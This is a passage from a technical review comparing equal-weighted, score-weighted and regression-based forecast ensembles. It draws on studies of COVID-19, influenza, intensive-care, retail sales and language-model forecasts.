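Missing forecasts were a more widespread problem in Europe. The score-weighted ensembles there used the ten best models, but about half of all contributing models covered only a few countries, and in many countries only a few of the ten had submitted a forecast. The score-weighted ensembles did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues suspect that the missing forecasts caused this, and suggest including all the models or estimating weights separately for each group of places that the same models cover.

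A new model poses the opposite problem, because it has forecasts but no record. An equal-weighted ensemble can use it in full on the first day, but a regression needs past forecasts to estimate its coefficient. In Bowman and colleagues' first version, the score-based formula adds up a model's reciprocal scores over the days it has forecast, so a model that has covered only the last five of the 20 days gets about half the weight of an equally good one with a full record. They found that equal weights could outperform the other methods when a well-calibrated new model joined, and recommended considering the equal-weighted ensemble whenever that happened.

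England's later official projections used equal weights throughout. Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024) note in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* that any other scheme would have to adapt to models entering and leaving the ensemble.

### Slow response when skill changes

Weights based on past scores lag behind changes in the models' performance. In the revised UK study, one model's forecasts of hospital beds in the Midlands improved until they were the best on July 7. The model's weight in the score-weighted ensemble was only 15% that day, 48% a week later and 87% two weeks later. By then the effective number of models was at most 1.3, and the ensemble was highly vulnerable if that model got worse again.

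Such a high weight is unusual for an inverse-score formula. It may be partly because Bowman and colleagues average the reciprocals of the daily scores, so a single very good day can greatly increase a model's weight. Suppose one model scores 1 and 19 on two days, and another scores 10 on both. Their average scores are equal, so the usual inverse-score formula would weight them equally. If the two days count equally, averaging the daily reciprocals gives the first model 84% of the weight.

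The US hub fared worse because its ensemble twice gave a model more weight just as the model's skill fell. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best relative WIS by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to wane, and a few weeks later its relative WIS was the worst. Another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, predicted the rise of the Omicron wave in January 2022 but then overshot near the peak.

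Ray and colleagues also calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight. Those weights were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, so last week's best weights would have been a poor guide to this week's.

Funk and colleagues tried training windows of one to five weeks for QRA, along with many other settings. The best version used only the latest set of past forecasts. This let it respond quickly, but its weights fluctuated widely. It scored somewhat better than equal weights, but most versions scored worse. Since they picked the best version after comparing all of them on the same forecasts, its advantage probably overstates what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

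### Intervals that ignore disagreement

Concentrated weights can also make an ensemble look too certain. An ensemble that mixes the models' probability distributions has a variance with two parts, as Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, set out:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i w_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i (\mu_i - \mu)^2$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of model i's forecast, and μ is the mean of the ensemble. The first part is the average of the models' own variances. The second measures how far apart their forecasts are, and it vanishes when one model has all the weight.

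Suppose that A, B and C have correct variances of 90, 100 and 110, but one day they forecast 470, 500 and 530 patients. With equal weights, the ensemble's variance is 100 + 600 = 700, a standard deviation of 26 patients. With all the weight on A, the standard deviation is 9.5, the same as on any other day. Disagreement this large would be extraordinary for these models and would suggest that at least one had stopped working as usual, but readers of an ensemble that rests on A would not see it.

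The extra width helps when the individual models are overconfident, but it can also be a disadvantage. On an ordinary day in the example, the mixture has a variance of about 113, while the mean's expected squared error is only 86.67, so the intervals are too wide. Howerton and colleagues explain that a mixture of well-calibrated but different forecasts is never well calibrated.

Ensembles that average quantiles, as many hubs do, lose most of this information even with equal weights. If the three forecasts above are normal distributions, averaging their quantiles gives a standard deviation of 10 patients however much the models disagree. Concentrating the weights therefore narrows such an ensemble only slightly further. Howerton and colleagues recommend averaging quantiles when the differences between models are mostly noise, and mixing the distributions when each model represents a genuinely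 possible future.

England's projections were equal-weighted mixtures of models that were often overconfident. Manley and colleagues evaluated them from November 2021 to December 2022. For hospital admissions, the models with the narrowest intervals missed the outcome most often. The ensemble's intervals were among the widest, but their coverage was closer to the nominal 50% and 90% than any single model's. The exception was at horizons under four days, where one model did slightly better at the 90% level.

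## Mean, score-based and regression-based ensembles on the same data

A score-weighted ensemble's error is usually within a few percent of the plain mean's when both are tested on the same forecasts. The errors of regression-based ensembles range from slightly smaller than the mean's to several times as large. Bowman and colleagues saw this pattern in the UK's early COVID-19 forecasts, though over only a few weeks. Four later comparisons cover more models and other kinds of data, and the plain mean failed in one of them.

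### The four comparisons

Amaral and colleagues combined nowcasts, which estimate a recent count before all the reports have arrived. Each day, eight models estimated Germany's final seven-day total of COVID-19 hospitalizations for that day and for each of the previous 28 days. The test ran for 81 days, from February to April 2022. The seven-day totals for neighboring days include mostly the same patients, and the test contains fewer than 12 separate weeks.

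Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, used a program that follows individual people to simulate 324 outbreaks, which differ in the disease's characteristics and in how much people move around. They fitted the weights of 14 models to a random half of these outbreaks, then forecast the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital in Sweden, France, the Czech Republic, Belgium and the US during 2020. For this test they refitted the models to each country's data but kept the weights from the simulations. They forecast every 20 days, which gives fewer than 20 forecasts per country at each horizon, so a few bad ones can change the averages.

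*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses two datasets from outside epidemiology. The first comes from the M5 competition, in which teams forecast Walmart's daily sales for 28 days. For 154 series, such as the sales of one store or department, Su and colleagues set the weights on the first 21 days and tested them on the last seven. The second is the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025, with weights based on the previous 16 quarters.

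*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) combines ten models of daily US COVID-19 cases and compares ensembles in 12 settings. The settings cover three waves, with two kinds of training window for each wave and two horizons for each window.

### Score-based weights against the plain mean

In the German data, four versions of inverse-score weighting all had about the same average WIS as the plain mean. One of them had the lowest WIS of any ensemble in the study, but Amaral and colleagues do not consider the margin meaningful. The results were similar for separate states and age groups.

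For the US cases, inverse-WIS weights had an average WIS of 24,915, which is 1.8% lower than the 25,381 for equal weights. Each ensemble did better in six of the 12 settings. The averages mostly reflect the larger waves, because the WIS is measured in numbers of cases. The best score in a setting was as low as 5,000 in the first wave and as high as 40,000 in the third.

The US weights were also based on how well each model fit its training data, not on its past forecasts. Karami and colleagues explain that some training windows were only ten days long, and that refitting the models on parts of them would have given unstable results. The comparison therefore can't show how weights based on past forecasts would have performed.

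For the M5 sales, Su and colleagues weighted the teams in inverse proportion to the variance of their errors. The table gives the root mean squared error, divided by the past error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales:

| Teams | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | Common-correlation weights | Stacking regression | Best single team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.351 | 0.430 | 0.381 |
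| 10 | 0.353 | 0.352 | 0.353 | 0.560 | 0.396 |
| 15 | 0.351 | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.935 | 0.397 |
| 20 | 0.354 | 0.351 | 0.345 | 2.314 | 0.390 |
| 50 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.352 | 0.788 | 0.387 |

Inverse-variance weights beat equal weights in every row, by 0.2% with five teams and by 1.7% with 50. The gain is larger with 50 teams probably because that group includes weaker teams, which get less weight under the formula. Giving all the weight to the team with the best recent record on each series (last column) produces an error 5% to 13% higher than the mean's.

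The results for small groups make the plain mean look better than it is. Su and colleagues chose the highest-ranked teams, and the competition ranked teams on the same 28 days that include the test week, so a forecaster could not have known the top five in advance. Qian and colleagues point out that selecting the best teams first also favors equal weights.

The survey data gave less consistent results. These errors are again relative to a naive forecast:

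| Target | Quarter | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | Stacking regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Current | 0.600 | 0.612 | 1.515 |
| GDP growth | Next | 1.597 | 1.591 | 2.257 |
| Change in unemployment | Current | 0.814 | 0.786 | 3.372 |
| Change in unemployment | Next | 2.713 | 2.594 | 2.521 |
| Inflation | Current | 0.761 | 0.815 | 1.200 |
| Inflation | Next | 1.197 | 1.217 | 1.598 |

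Inverse-variance weights performed between 4% better and 7% worse than equal weights. Su and colleagues suggest that past performance is a less reliable guide here because the panel of forecasters keeps changing. They also estimate each forecaster's variance from only the quarters that person answered, which favors forecasters who skipped quarters that were hard to forecast.

### Regression with too few past outcomes

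The stacking regression in both tables is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients. Its coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. On the M5 data, its error was 24% higher than the mean's with five teams and more than six times the mean's with 20.

Su and colleagues attribute this to extreme coefficients and to having about as many coefficients as past observations. The peak at 20 teams fits that explanation. There, the regression fits 20 coefficients and an intercept to 21 days of data, so without a penalty, exactly one set of values would reproduce all 21 days, however extreme those values were. The penalty was evidently too weak to help much. With 50 teams, many sets would reproduce the data, and the penalty can select one with small coefficients.

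The rule that estimating K weights from n observations raises the squared error by a fraction (K − 1)/n assumes that n is much larger than K, so it is unreliable for 15 teams and 21 days. It implies a root mean squared error about 29% above the optimum, whereas the regression's error was 166% above the mean's.

Stacking also had the largest error in five of the six rows of survey results. The exception was unemployment one quarter ahead, where its error was 7% lower than the mean's. That advantage may come from a single forecast, because US unemployment jumped by about nine percentage points in the spring of 2020, and a miss of that size, once squared, outweighs the errors from the other 101 quarters combined.

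Amaral and colleagues also tried quantile regression with unrestricted weights, but it was "poorly behaved" and they left it out of their comparison. They point to the strong correlations between the models' quantiles as a reason. With eight models and seven quantile levels, the regression needs 56 coefficients if all 29 horizons share them, or 1,624 if each horizon has its own.

### Allowing for correlation with one extra number

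The common-correlation weights in the M5 table are a compromise between score-based weights and a full regression. They use the formula for optimal weights but assume that every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation, so with 50 teams there is one correlation to estimate instead of 1,225. These weights did slightly worse than the mean with five teams, but 2.3% better with 15 and 4.2% better with 50. Su and colleagues also estimated every correlation separately, and those weights did significantly worse.

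In the invented example with models A, B and C, the pairwise correlations are 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76. Replacing all three with 0.8 gives weights of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.11 and an expected squared error of 85.6. These weights achieve 85% of the possible gain over the mean, compared with a third for inverse-score weights.

But the method is sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. If the forecaster estimates it as 0.9, the weights become 0.82, 0.30 and −0.11, and the expected squared error rises to 88.8, above the mean's 86.7. In the survey data, where few forecasters had complete records, the common-correlation weights did worse than equal weights on average for all three targets.

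### Correcting a bias that the models share

Amaral and colleagues also tested an adjustable version of inverse-score weighting. It uses the power formula, with θ fitted to past data, and rescales the combined forecast to correct biases that all the models share:

$$q = x + \phi \sum_i w_i\,(q_i - x)$$

Here x is the number of hospitalizations reported so far, $q_i$ is model i's quantile for the final number, and φ is a fitted scaling factor. If hospitals have reported 400 patients and the weighted average of the models is 500, a φ of 1.1 raises the ensemble's forecast to 510.

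At the national level, all four versions of the adjustable ensemble had a somewhat higher (worse) WIS than either the plain mean or inverse-score weights. For the 16 states, which provide 16 times as much data, it scored very slightly better than the plain mean and very slightly worse than inverse-score weights. For the age groups, it again did worse than both.

The loss may come from the fitted scaling factor rather than the unequal weights. Amaral and colleagues also tested the formula with θ = 0, which gives the plain mean with a fitted scaling factor. This ensemble did worse than the plain mean without rescaling, and worse than some single models given the same kind of correction.

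This is surprising because rescaling the models individually improved almost all of them. Yet the average of the rescaled models was also worse than the average of the originals. Amaral and colleagues suggest that applying the same correction to every model makes the forecasts more alike, which would leave less independent error for averaging to cancel.

### Keeping only the best models

An ensemble can also use past scores to choose models and then give the chosen ones equal weights. In the German data, the mean of the four best models at any time scored about the same as the mean of all eight. When the models were chosen daily, the ensemble scored close to the full one as long as it kept at least three models.

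Amaral and colleagues also scored all 218 fixed groups of three to seven of the eight models, which shows how much a perfect choice could have gained. Only a few groups scored better than the full ensemble, and only slightly. Dropping models could save effort, but it offered almost no gain in accuracy.

Béchade and colleagues varied the models and weights by epidemic phase. They defined five phases by the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. For each phase, their ensemble keeps the five models with the best average rank and weights them in inverse proportion to that rank, so the effective number of models is at most five out of 14.

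On the simulated outbreaks not used for training, this ensemble had the best average WIS rank, closely followed by the median. It needed only about 15% of the outbreaks (about 50) to do this well. The simulations favor trained weights because the same program generated the training and test outbreaks.

### Simulated weights on real outbreaks

The real outbreaks were a harder test. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, so 0.22 means the forecasts missed by 22% on average. These averages leave out the worst 5% of each method's forecasts. The last column ranks the methods by WIS at the 7-day horizon, on a scale from 0 (always best) to 1 (always worst).

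| Method | Error, 7 days | Error, 14 days | Average WIS rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.22 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Regression with intercept | 0.67 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| Weights that sum to one, fitted to point forecasts | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Weights that sum to one, fitted to the WIS | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Rank weights by phase | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Baseline (average of the past week) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

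At seven days, the unrestricted regression had three times the error of the mean, while the regressions whose weights sum to one did about 30% better than the mean. A shortage of data can explain little of the unrestricted regression's failure, because the simulations supplied more than a thousand forecasts for fitting 14 weights and an intercept.

The models' relative skill, however, changed between the simulations and the real outbreaks, and weights fitted to the simulations could not account for that change. In the simulations, a simple exponential curve had the lowest 7-day percentage error of the 14 models, and a Bayesian regression on the previous 20 days came eleventh. On the real data, the Bayesian regression came first and the exponential curve ranked near the middle.

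The comparison between the regressions does not isolate the effect of requiring the weights to sum to one. The unrestricted regression also has an intercept, and it minimizes squared errors, which are largest in the biggest outbreaks. The restricted regression for point forecasts minimizes what Béchade and colleagues call the root mean squared error, but they take the root for each forecast separately, so in effect it minimizes absolute errors. An intercept can increase percentage errors especially when few patients are in hospital. Ten extra patients are a 1% error when there are 1,000 patients and a 100% error when there are ten.

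### How the plain mean failed

At 14 days, the plain mean missed by 145% on average, nearly four times the baseline's error. The median was the only ensemble to beat the baseline at that horizon. One of the 14 models also beat it, with an error of 0.31, but nobody could have known beforehand which model would.

The mean did poorly because of occasional extreme forecasts, which Béchade and colleagues attribute to failures in fitting the models. Its error is higher than 0.71, the average of the 14 models' errors, although the absolute error of a mean can never exceed the average absolute error of its components when all are measured on the same forecasts. Here they are not, because each model's figure leaves out that model's own worst 5% of forecasts. If the models fail on different days, up to 70% of the days could include a forecast missing from some model's figure, and leaving out the ensemble's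 worst 5% removes only a few of those days. Grimbeck, in *Infectious Disease Forecasting Using Multi-Model Ensembles*, treats such outlying models as a separate influence on an ensemble's accuracy, alongside bias, error variance and correlation.

Score-based weights would offer some protection against an extreme forecast from one model, though Béchade and colleagues did not test a simple inverse-score ensemble. The least accurate of their models had a 14-day error of 3.43. Weighting the models in inverse proportion to their errors on the real data would reduce that model's weight from 7.1%, the equal weight, to 1.0%. If it then forecast 10,000 patients while the other 13 models forecast 500, it would raise the ensemble's forecast by about 100 patients instead of 679. But a model that fails for the first time would still have a normal weight.

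Such failures can do more harm when an ensemble uses fewer models. The rank-weighted ensemble excludes the models with the poorest records, but it gives each of the remaining five a weight of about a fifth. This may be why its error rose from 0.15 at seven days to 0.56 at 14, while the median's rose only from 0.14 to 0.27.

### Effects on the intervals

Weights that barely change the point forecast can still change the interval widths. In the German data, the wider intervals from inverse-score weighting had coverage closer to the nominal level nationally and for the age groups. Choosing the best four models also improved coverage somewhat, but neither method meaningfully improved the WIS. Amaral and colleagues note that the WIS penalizes overconfidence only mildly, so a forecaster who cares about coverage should check it separately.

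The two sum-to-one regressions in the table of real outbreaks had almost the same point errors, but their average WIS ranks were 0.51 and 0.20. They differed only in that the better one had its weights fitted to the WIS. Weights chosen for the point forecast can produce poor intervals, particularly if some of the weights are negative. For example, if one model's interval extends 20 patients either side of its forecast and another's extends 40, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 produce an ensemble interval that extends only 10.

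In the US data, inverse-WIS weights left coverage almost unchanged. The 95% intervals contained the outcome 75.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for equal weights. Coverage depended more on how the ensemble used the weights. Karami and colleagues tested two versions of EXP3, an algorithm that gradually shifts weight toward models that fit recent days well. One version averaged the models' simulated paths, and its 95% intervals contained the outcome 82% of the time. The other picked one model at random for each path and day, using the weights as probabilities, which amounts to mixing the distributions. Its coverage was 91%, but its intervals were more than 50% wider. Its WIS was the lowest in the study, though only 1.3% below that of the averaging version.

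Another of their algorithms, the upper confidence bound method (UCB), concentrates the weights. It tries each model once and then favors the one with the smallest average squared error. A model's weight is the share of days on which UCB selected it. With ten models and a ten-day window, every model therefore has a weight of one tenth, as in the plain mean. With an 80-day window, UCB can select one model up to 71 times, which would reduce the effective number of models to 1.3.

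Overall, the averaging version of UCB had a WIS 3.6% higher than the equal-weighted ensemble's. Its intervals were 22% narrower and contained the outcome only 70.5% of the time. Since the ten-day windows should produce equal weights, this worse performance presumably comes from the longer windows, where the weights can concentrate.

### Weights or a median

On the real outbreaks, much of the benefit of trained weights may have come from protection against failing models, which the median provides without training. Replacing the mean with the median reduced the 7-day error from 0.22 to 0.14, and replacing equal weights with fitted weights that sum to one reduced it to 0.15. These gains overlap because a fitted weight near zero also removes an unreliable model. The results do not show whether weights would still help an ensemble already protected from extreme forecasts.

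Robust averages matter much less when no forecaster fails badly. Su and colleagues tested a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme forecasts, and a Winsorized mean, which replaces them with the nearest remaining value. On the M5 data, both were within 2% of the plain mean for every number of teams. On the survey data, they were within 1% for each target, averaged over the two horizons. In the German data, the plain mean and the median both scored better than all eight models.

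Su and colleagues' own method combines past performance with a check on today's forecasts. In one version, it chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimize

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,(f_i - \bar f)^2 + \lambda \sum_i (w_i - s_i)^2$$

where $\bar f$ is the plain mean of today's forecasts and $s_i$ is a weight based on past errors. The first term reduces the weight of a forecast far from the others, and the second keeps the weights close to $s_i$. The forecaster sets λ, which controls the balance between the two, by testing values on past data.

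In the invented example, with inverse-score weights as $s_i$ and λ = 100, the weights of A, B and C are 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28. The forecast is 501.6, almost the same as with the inverse-score weights alone. When the earlier typing error changes C's forecast to 807, C's weight drops to 0.11 and the ensemble forecast is 534, compared with 602 for the plain mean and 501 for the median.

Averaged over six versions, this method beat the plain mean by 2.3% to 6.2% on the M5 data and by 2.5% to 5.7% on the survey data. However, distrusting an unusual forecast can be a mistake because, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, the forecaster may have private information. At the start of a new wave, for example, the method would reduce the weight of the only model that correctly predicted rapid growth.

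A cleaner test of weighting would compare a weighted median with an unweighted one, since both resist extreme forecasts. None of these four studies makes this comparison, but Ray and colleagues used weighted medians for the US COVID-19 forecasts. They concluded that giving some forecasters more weight can help when those forecasters have a stable record of good performance.

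## When performance weights do beat equal weights

Performance weights clearly beat equal weights when the models differ widely in skill, the differences last, and there are enough data to measure them. Suppose the variance of model C's own error in the invented example is 200 instead of 30. The plain mean then has an expected squared error of 105.6, and inverse-score weights reduce it by 15%, to 89.5. With the original models, the reduction was half a percent.

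The weights help only if C remains the weakest model. If A and C swapped skill levels after the forecaster set the weights, the error would be 124.0, 17% higher than the mean's. Regression also needs less data to exploit a large difference in skill. It would overtake the mean after roughly ten training days instead of 140, though the break-even formula is only a rough guide with so few days.

### COVID-19 deaths and cases

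Ray and colleagues compared a weighted median with an unweighted one. They tried many versions on US forecasts up to April 2021, fixed their choices on May 3, 2021, and tested them on new forecasts until March 2022. The version they chose took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and weighted them with the exponential formula.

During development, the weighted median beat the unweighted median for both cases and deaths. In the later test, it beat the unweighted median only for deaths. For cases, its average WIS was higher (worse) by about 2,400 cases per state-level forecast.

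A few models forecast deaths well throughout, notably Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes. The weighted ensemble gave them more weight and beat the unweighted median in nearly every week. Ray and colleagues think deaths are easier to forecast because reported cases rise and fall before deaths do. A model that uses recent cases well can therefore anticipate successive turning points in deaths and keep its advantage.

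Cases have no comparable early signal. The models with the best recent record were often extending the current trend, which works until the wave turns. Their good scores reflected the phase of the epidemic more than lasting skill. Giving them more weight made the ensemble overshoot further at case peaks, whereas performance weighting reduced the overshoot for deaths. Karlen-pypm was among the most reliable models for deaths but erratic for cases, so a model's good record on one target may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

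These comparisons mix two effects, because the weighted ensemble used ten selected models and the unweighted one used them all. A later experiment limited the weight any one model could receive, which comes closer to separating the effects. A limit of 0.1, which forces equal weights on the same ten models, was too strict for both cases and deaths. For deaths, any limit of about 0.3 or higher gave much the same score, because the ensemble rarely gave one model a large weight. For cases, limits near 0.2 or 0.3 did best, and most of the improvement over unlimited weights came near the peaks. Ray and colleagues ran this experiment after seeing the failures for cases, so the results probably overstate how much the limits would have helped at the time. Still, they suggest that moderately unequal weights can do better than equal or unlimited weights.

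### Three influenza seasons

Frutos and colleagues applied the same exponential formula to forecasts of US influenza hospital admissions from the 2022–23, 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons. They built weighted medians and weighted means with training windows of two, four and six weeks. The table gives each ensemble's WIS relative to that of the unweighted median, so 0.91 means a score 9% better:

| Ensemble and window | US, 2022–23 | US, 2023–24 | US, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
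|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

At least one weighted ensemble beat the unweighted median in every column, but nobody could have known beforehand which one would. Nationally, the 4-week median was narrowly the best in the first season, the 6-week median in the second and the 2-week mean in the third. A forecaster who used the previous season's best national ensemble would have scored 1.11 in 2023–24 and 1.08 in 2024–25, worse than the unweighted median both times.

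The weighted means differ from the unweighted median both in having unequal weights and in averaging the forecasts. In 2022–23, the averaging seems to have caused their failure, since weighted medians based on the same formula scored between 0.97 and 1.10. The 6-week mean had a WIS of 9,301 that season, but its central forecast missed by an average of only 5,453 admissions, which would have been its WIS without the intervals. The intervals therefore made the score far worse. This suggests that a few models had extreme outer quantiles, which would pull a mean but hardly affect a median.

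Using a mean instead of a median may also explain part of the best result. In 2024–25, the national weighted means scored about 0.1 lower than the weighted medians for every window. So perhaps half of the 20% improvement from the 2-week weighted mean came from using a mean and half from the weights. The study doesn't include an unweighted mean, which would have separated the two effects.

The state results look steadier. Both 2-week ensembles beat the unweighted median in all three seasons, although the gain shrank from more than 10% to about 4% or less. This is weak evidence for a 2-week window, because if each result were a coin toss, each scheme would have a one-in-eight chance of beating the median in all three seasons. With six schemes, an average of 0.75 schemes would do so by chance.

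Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows suit volatile seasons such as 2024–25, which had several peaks, while long windows suit stable ones. To choose between them, a forecaster would have to recognize during the season which kind it was. The record also starts again every autumn because the teams change their models. The comparison of windows could begin only after six weeks of forecasts, so in 2022–23, when the epidemic came early, it missed much of the period before the peak.

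### Learning weights from simulated outbreaks

A forecaster who lacks past data can simulate some. In *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting*, Murph, Beesley and colleagues (2026) generated 60,000 artificial outbreaks with equations for how infections spread through a population. They cut each outbreak off at a random point and had nine simple models forecast what came next. They described each outbreak by ten features, such as its recent growth and the time since its last peak, then trained a machine-learning model to learn which weights work best for which features.

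For a real outbreak, the method, called epiFFORMA, calculates the same features and uses them to look up the weights. It doesn't use the models' past scores on that outbreak, so it needs no track record and doesn't assume that the recent best model will stay the best. It relies on a more specific lasting difference, for example that some models usually forecast too high just after a peak.

Murph and colleagues tested epiFFORMA on 11 real datasets covering ten diseases, from smallpox to COVID-19. On average, its mean absolute error was 87.9% of the equal-weighted ensemble's and its root mean squared error was 93.7%. In absolute error, it did worse than equal weights only on mumps, and only slightly. It did best right after a peak and when cases began to surge. Before a peak, it performed much like equal weights. About 40% of the sets of weights it produced were close to equal.

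Part of this gain may come from protection against extreme forecasts. epiFFORMA weights forecasts by their rank, from lowest to highest, and not by which model produced them. If three models forecast 498, 501 and 507 patients, it might give 0.2 to the lowest forecast, 0.6 to the middle one and 0.2 to the highest. If it gave all the weight to the middle forecast, the ensemble would be a median. Murph and colleagues compared epiFFORMA with a plain mean but not with a median. In Béchade and colleagues' study, which also trained weights on simulated outbreaks, weights that beat the mean by about 30% did no better than the median.

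The two ensembles also contained slightly different models. The equal-weighted one left out a model that forecasts a mirror image of the recent past, because such a forecast is only reasonable near a peak. epiFFORMA could include this model and reduce its influence away from peaks. A real advantage of weights that depend on the situation is that specialized models can contribute when useful without doing much harm at other times.

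### Many patients, many variables

Intensive care units produce far more data than an epidemic does. In *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) used five databases of intensive-care stays to forecast up to 94 variables over the next 24 hours, including heart rate, laboratory values and drug doses. They combined 14 models and fitted separate weights for each variable. They chose the method before opening the test data.

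The fitted weights had to be non-negative and sum to one. The final weights were a weighted average of the fitted weights and fixed rank weights, with the fitted weights counting for n/(n + 500) when a variable had n observations. With 500 observations, each set of weights counted for half, and with 4,500 the fitted weights counted for 90%.

Fracarolli and Riezler report the reduction in mean squared error compared with the best single model, averaged over the databases. The last column converts these averages into an approximate comparison with the plain mean:

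| Method | Change from the best single model | Change from the plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights, mixed with rank weights | −8.7% | −4.1% |
| Rank weights, all 14 models | −7.9% | −3.3% |
| Equal weights, best five models for each variable | −7.0% | −2.3% |
| Inverse-score weights | −6.3% | −1.6% |
| Regression without restrictions on the weights | −4.9% | −0.1% |
| Plain mean of all 14 models | −4.8% | 0 |
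| Bayesian model averaging | −3.3% | +1.5% |

The fitted weights gained 8.67% and the best fixed rule 7.89%, from which the paper concludes that the forecast combination puzzle "does not reproduce here". That fixed rule already uses past errors, because it applies the 1/i rank formula to each variable, giving the best-ranked model a weight of 0.31 and the worst 0.02. The comparison therefore shows that fitting the weights adds 0.8 points to a simpler form of performance weighting. The fitted weights beat equal weights by more, about 4%.

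Much of that advantage comes from choosing good models for each variable. An equal-weighted ensemble of the five models with the best overall record beat the best single model by 4.9%. Choosing the best five separately for each variable raised this to 7.0%, while switching those five from equal to rank weights added only 0.2 percentage points. Once the weak models are removed, the remaining ones are similar enough that the weights matter little.

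The best model also differs from one variable to another. In the largest database, repeating the last recorded value got no weight for heart rate, which is recorded almost hourly, but it got the largest weight, 0.29, for lactate, a blood value measured far less often. Fitting one set of weights for all the variables gained 7.1%, while fitting separate weights for each variable, without mixing in rank weights, gained 9.2%.

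Fitting the weights helped because there was enough data. Each variable has 14 weights, of which 13 are free. The largest database had about 12,200 stays for fitting them. If each stay counts as one independent observation, estimating the weights reduces accuracy by about 0.1%. In the smallest, which had 710 stays from a German hospital, the loss is 1.8%, and more for variables missing from many stays. In trials with half of the 710 stays, the gain from fitting ranged from 1% to 11%, depending on which half Fracarolli and Riezler used.

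Even with abundant data, the unrestricted regression sometimes did worse than the best single model. It was 14.5% worse on one database in a trial with half of the fitting data, and 1.8% worse on another in the final test. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.82 to 0.87, and some variables had fewer observations than there were models.

### One strong model among weaker ones

The equal-weighted mean's performance in this study depends on which models it includes. One of the 14 models always predicts the variable's long-run average, and its error in the largest database was more than twice the best model's. Few forecasters would give that model a fourteenth of the weight, as the equal-weighted mean does.

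Fracarolli and Riezler later tested wide differences in performance more directly by removing two models and adding three. One of the new models, a boosted-tree model, had an error 1.7% to 11.1% lower than the strongest neural network's. Equal weighting of the resulting 15 models did no better overall than the tree model alone. It was 2.3% worse on the smallest database, 0.8% better on the largest and within 1% on the rest. Rank weights beat the tree model by 1.4% to 4.4%, and fitted weights by 2.9% to 5.9%, although the result for one database was not statistically significant.

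The weaker models still added useful information, but an equal-weighted ensemble gave them too much weight. The tree model was best for laboratory values and rarely recorded variables, while neural networks did better on drug doses. These additional tests came after the main results, so they are less conclusive than the original comparison.

### Repeated runs of one forecaster

Language models can forecast events such as elections and company announcements by searching for news and estimating a probability. The same system's answers can vary between runs, depending on what it finds and on randomness in the model. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran their system ten times on each of 498 questions. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, compared with 0.1140 for the mean of the ten forecasts and 0.1138 for their median.

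The run numbers are arbitrary here, so run 3 on one question has no more in common with run 3 on the next question than with run 7. A good past score for run 3 is therefore luck and doesn't justify a higher weight. All the runs have the same expected error and the same covariance with one another, so equal weights are optimal.

The scores for one run and for ten imply that about 0.1135 of the Brier score comes from errors common to all the runs, which averaging would not remove. Averaging five runs would give a score of about 0.1145. This agrees with a separate test by Alur and colleagues, in which most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

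They also asked a language model to read the ten forecasts and pick the best. Its choices scored 0.1191, barely better than the 0.1199 of a randomly chosen run in the same comparison. Picking one run gives it all the weight and loses the benefit of averaging. A different version improved the score to 0.1125. It looked for where the runs disagreed, searched for more information, and replaced the mean only when it was highly confident in its revision. That gain came from new evidence, which reweighting the original ten forecasts could not have supplied.

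### A market and four language models

Prediction markets are a much stronger rival. Traders there buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability forecast. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, gave four language models from different companies the same search results for 150 questions from two such markets and hid the prices from them. On the 144 questions with a known outcome, the last forecasts before the event scored as follows:

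| Weight of the four models together | Weight of the market | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.189 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.179 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.176 |

The less weight the models had, the better the forecast. The Brier score of a blend depends on the scores of its two parts and on the average product of their errors, C:

$$B = w^2 B_{\text{models}} + (1-w)^2 B_{\text{market}} + 2w(1-w)\,C$$

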